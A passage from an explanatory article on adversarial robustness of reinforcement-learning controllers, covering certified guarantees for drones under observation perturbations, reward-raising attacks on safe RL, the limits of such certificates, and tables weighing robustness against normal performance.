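where B is the square root of the sum of all the squared perturbation sizes in the flight. Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. The attacker may react to everything that has happened so far, as long as it can't predict the noise.

B² is proportional to the total energy the drone receives from the attacker, so this guarantee is much stronger against an attacker with a small battery. Suppose σ is 0.1, 99% of flights succeed with this noise, and the attacker is 100 metres away in free space. Each attack changes the observation by 0.01, as in the distance calculation.

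| Steps attacked, out of 1,000 | B | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 20% |

The attacker can choose which steps to attack, or use the same energy in one strong burst, without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee depends heavily on how well the policy performs with the added noise. If only 80% of flights succeed without an attack, the guarantee against 100 attacked steps falls to 44%.

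### When the attacker raises the reward

Safe reinforcement learning, also called constrained reinforcement learning, trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a cost, such as the time spent too close to obstacles, below a limit.

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker can make a policy trained to stay within a cost limit unsafe by increasing its reward. The trained policy is supposed to earn the most reward that the limit allows, so earning more means breaking the limit. For example, false readings might make obstacles seem further from a car than they are. The car would drive faster and earn more reward, so an operator who monitors only the reward wouldn't notice a problem.

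They also prove two limits on the extra cost. If D is again the share of probability that the attacker can shift, then

one false observation: extra cost ≤ 2DC · (q + β/(1 − β))

all observations false: extra cost ≤ 2DC · (q + β/(1 − β)) · (1/(1 − β) + 4βD/(1 − β)²)

where C is the largest cost in one step and q is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. The second formula measures the extra cost from the allowed limit.

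With D = 0.1%, C = 1, q = 10% and β = 0.99, one false observation can add at most 0.2 to the cost. If every observation is false, the guarantee allows the total cost to rise by up to 27.7, out of a maximum of 100. A tiny effect on each decision can therefore still add up to a serious safety problem over the whole run.

Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training with attackers that raise the cost or the reward helped policies stay within the limit. Chen and colleagues found that a policy can score well on its task but behave unsafely when conditions change. Two policies for opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm both scored 99.6%, but one stayed within its joint-position limit in 84% of runs and the other in none. The safer policy was trained with a penalty for actions whose safety was uncertain.

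### What the bounds leave out

A certificate for small changes doesn't automatically cover missing messages. Suppose the drone uses its last position measurement whenever a new one fails to arrive. At 5 metres per second, the old measurement is off by another 20 centimetres after each loss. A certificate for position errors of up to half a metre would cover two losses in a row but not three.

Lost commands differ from altered observations because the policy may have chosen correctly and the motors never received the command. Engineers can bound such an attack by how many seconds the jamming lasts, as classical control theory does, but not by how much the observation changes.

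Training can also include delays and losses. Robust policies trained without them may do badly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a delay reduced even the strongest methods' scores on Hopper by about two thirds, because a late command makes a balancing robot fall.

Large patches change the input by far more than any practical certified radius. If a patch covers 5% of an Atari policy's input and turns black pixels white, the change has a size of about 38, or 3,800 times the radius of 0.01. Noise strong enough to certify a change that large would hide the whole image. A proof would have to limit the patch's area instead of the size of the change. Training against patches is easier. The robot-arm defence still succeeded in 71% of simulated runs after the attacker redesigned the patch.

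The size of a change to an image is also a poor measure of its effect on a controller. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Strong blur reduced the model's performance to a third, while a brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much barely affected it. Under a certificate based on size, the brightness change would wrongly count as more dangerous.

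When a second drone blocks the landing pad, the first drone still observes the true state (ν(s) = s), so even a perfect certificate holds although the first drone cannot land. Engineers can include other participants in training, but a Go program trained through nine rounds of attacks still lost 81% of its games to a new attacker.

They can also replace the bound on observations with a bound on what other participants can physically do. A drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second can move at most one metre in 0.2 seconds, and the policy could plan for every position within that range. This would help prevent collisions, but it wouldn't make the second drone take off.

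### Is the protection worth its cost?

For each robot, the table uses results from Andam and colleagues to compare the policy with the highest normal score and the one with the highest score under attack. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many runs an attacker would have to disrupt before the more robust policy earned more on average.

| Robot | Best without an attack | Best under attack | Attacked runs needed |
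|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,903 → 3,728 | 4,983 → 4,802 | 46% |
| Hopper | 3,555 → 1,129 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 72% |
| Walker2d | 6,403 → 185 | 5,585 → 4,644 | 15% |

On Hopper, the extra robustness would improve average performance only if attacks were more common than normal operation. On Walker2d, it would do so at a much lower attack frequency. An average understates the benefit if one failure destroys the machine.

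A stricter robustness requirement doesn't always make a controller more robust. When Andam and colleagues lowered the allowed loss from 20% to 10% for one of their methods on HalfCheetah, its reward under one type of attack fell from 4,680 to 888.

These figures assume an attacker who can use the full perturbation at every step. An attacker with a limited battery can't, so critics can reasonably object that the worst case is too pessimistic and that engineers give up normal performance for protection they don't need. The whole-flight guarantee supports this objection, since limiting the attacker to 100 of 1,000 steps raised the guaranteed success rate from 20% to 91%.

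The objection is weaker for machines that fail quickly, such as the simulated quadrotor that crashed after less than a second of jamming. An attacker could realistically attack every step for one second, though not for a long flight.

Alternating training could model the attacker's battery by letting the attacker observe its remaining energy and subtracting the energy each perturbation uses. The policy would then train against an attacker that has to choose when to attack, and might lose less of its normal performance. The attackers used to produce the scores in these tables had no energy limit.
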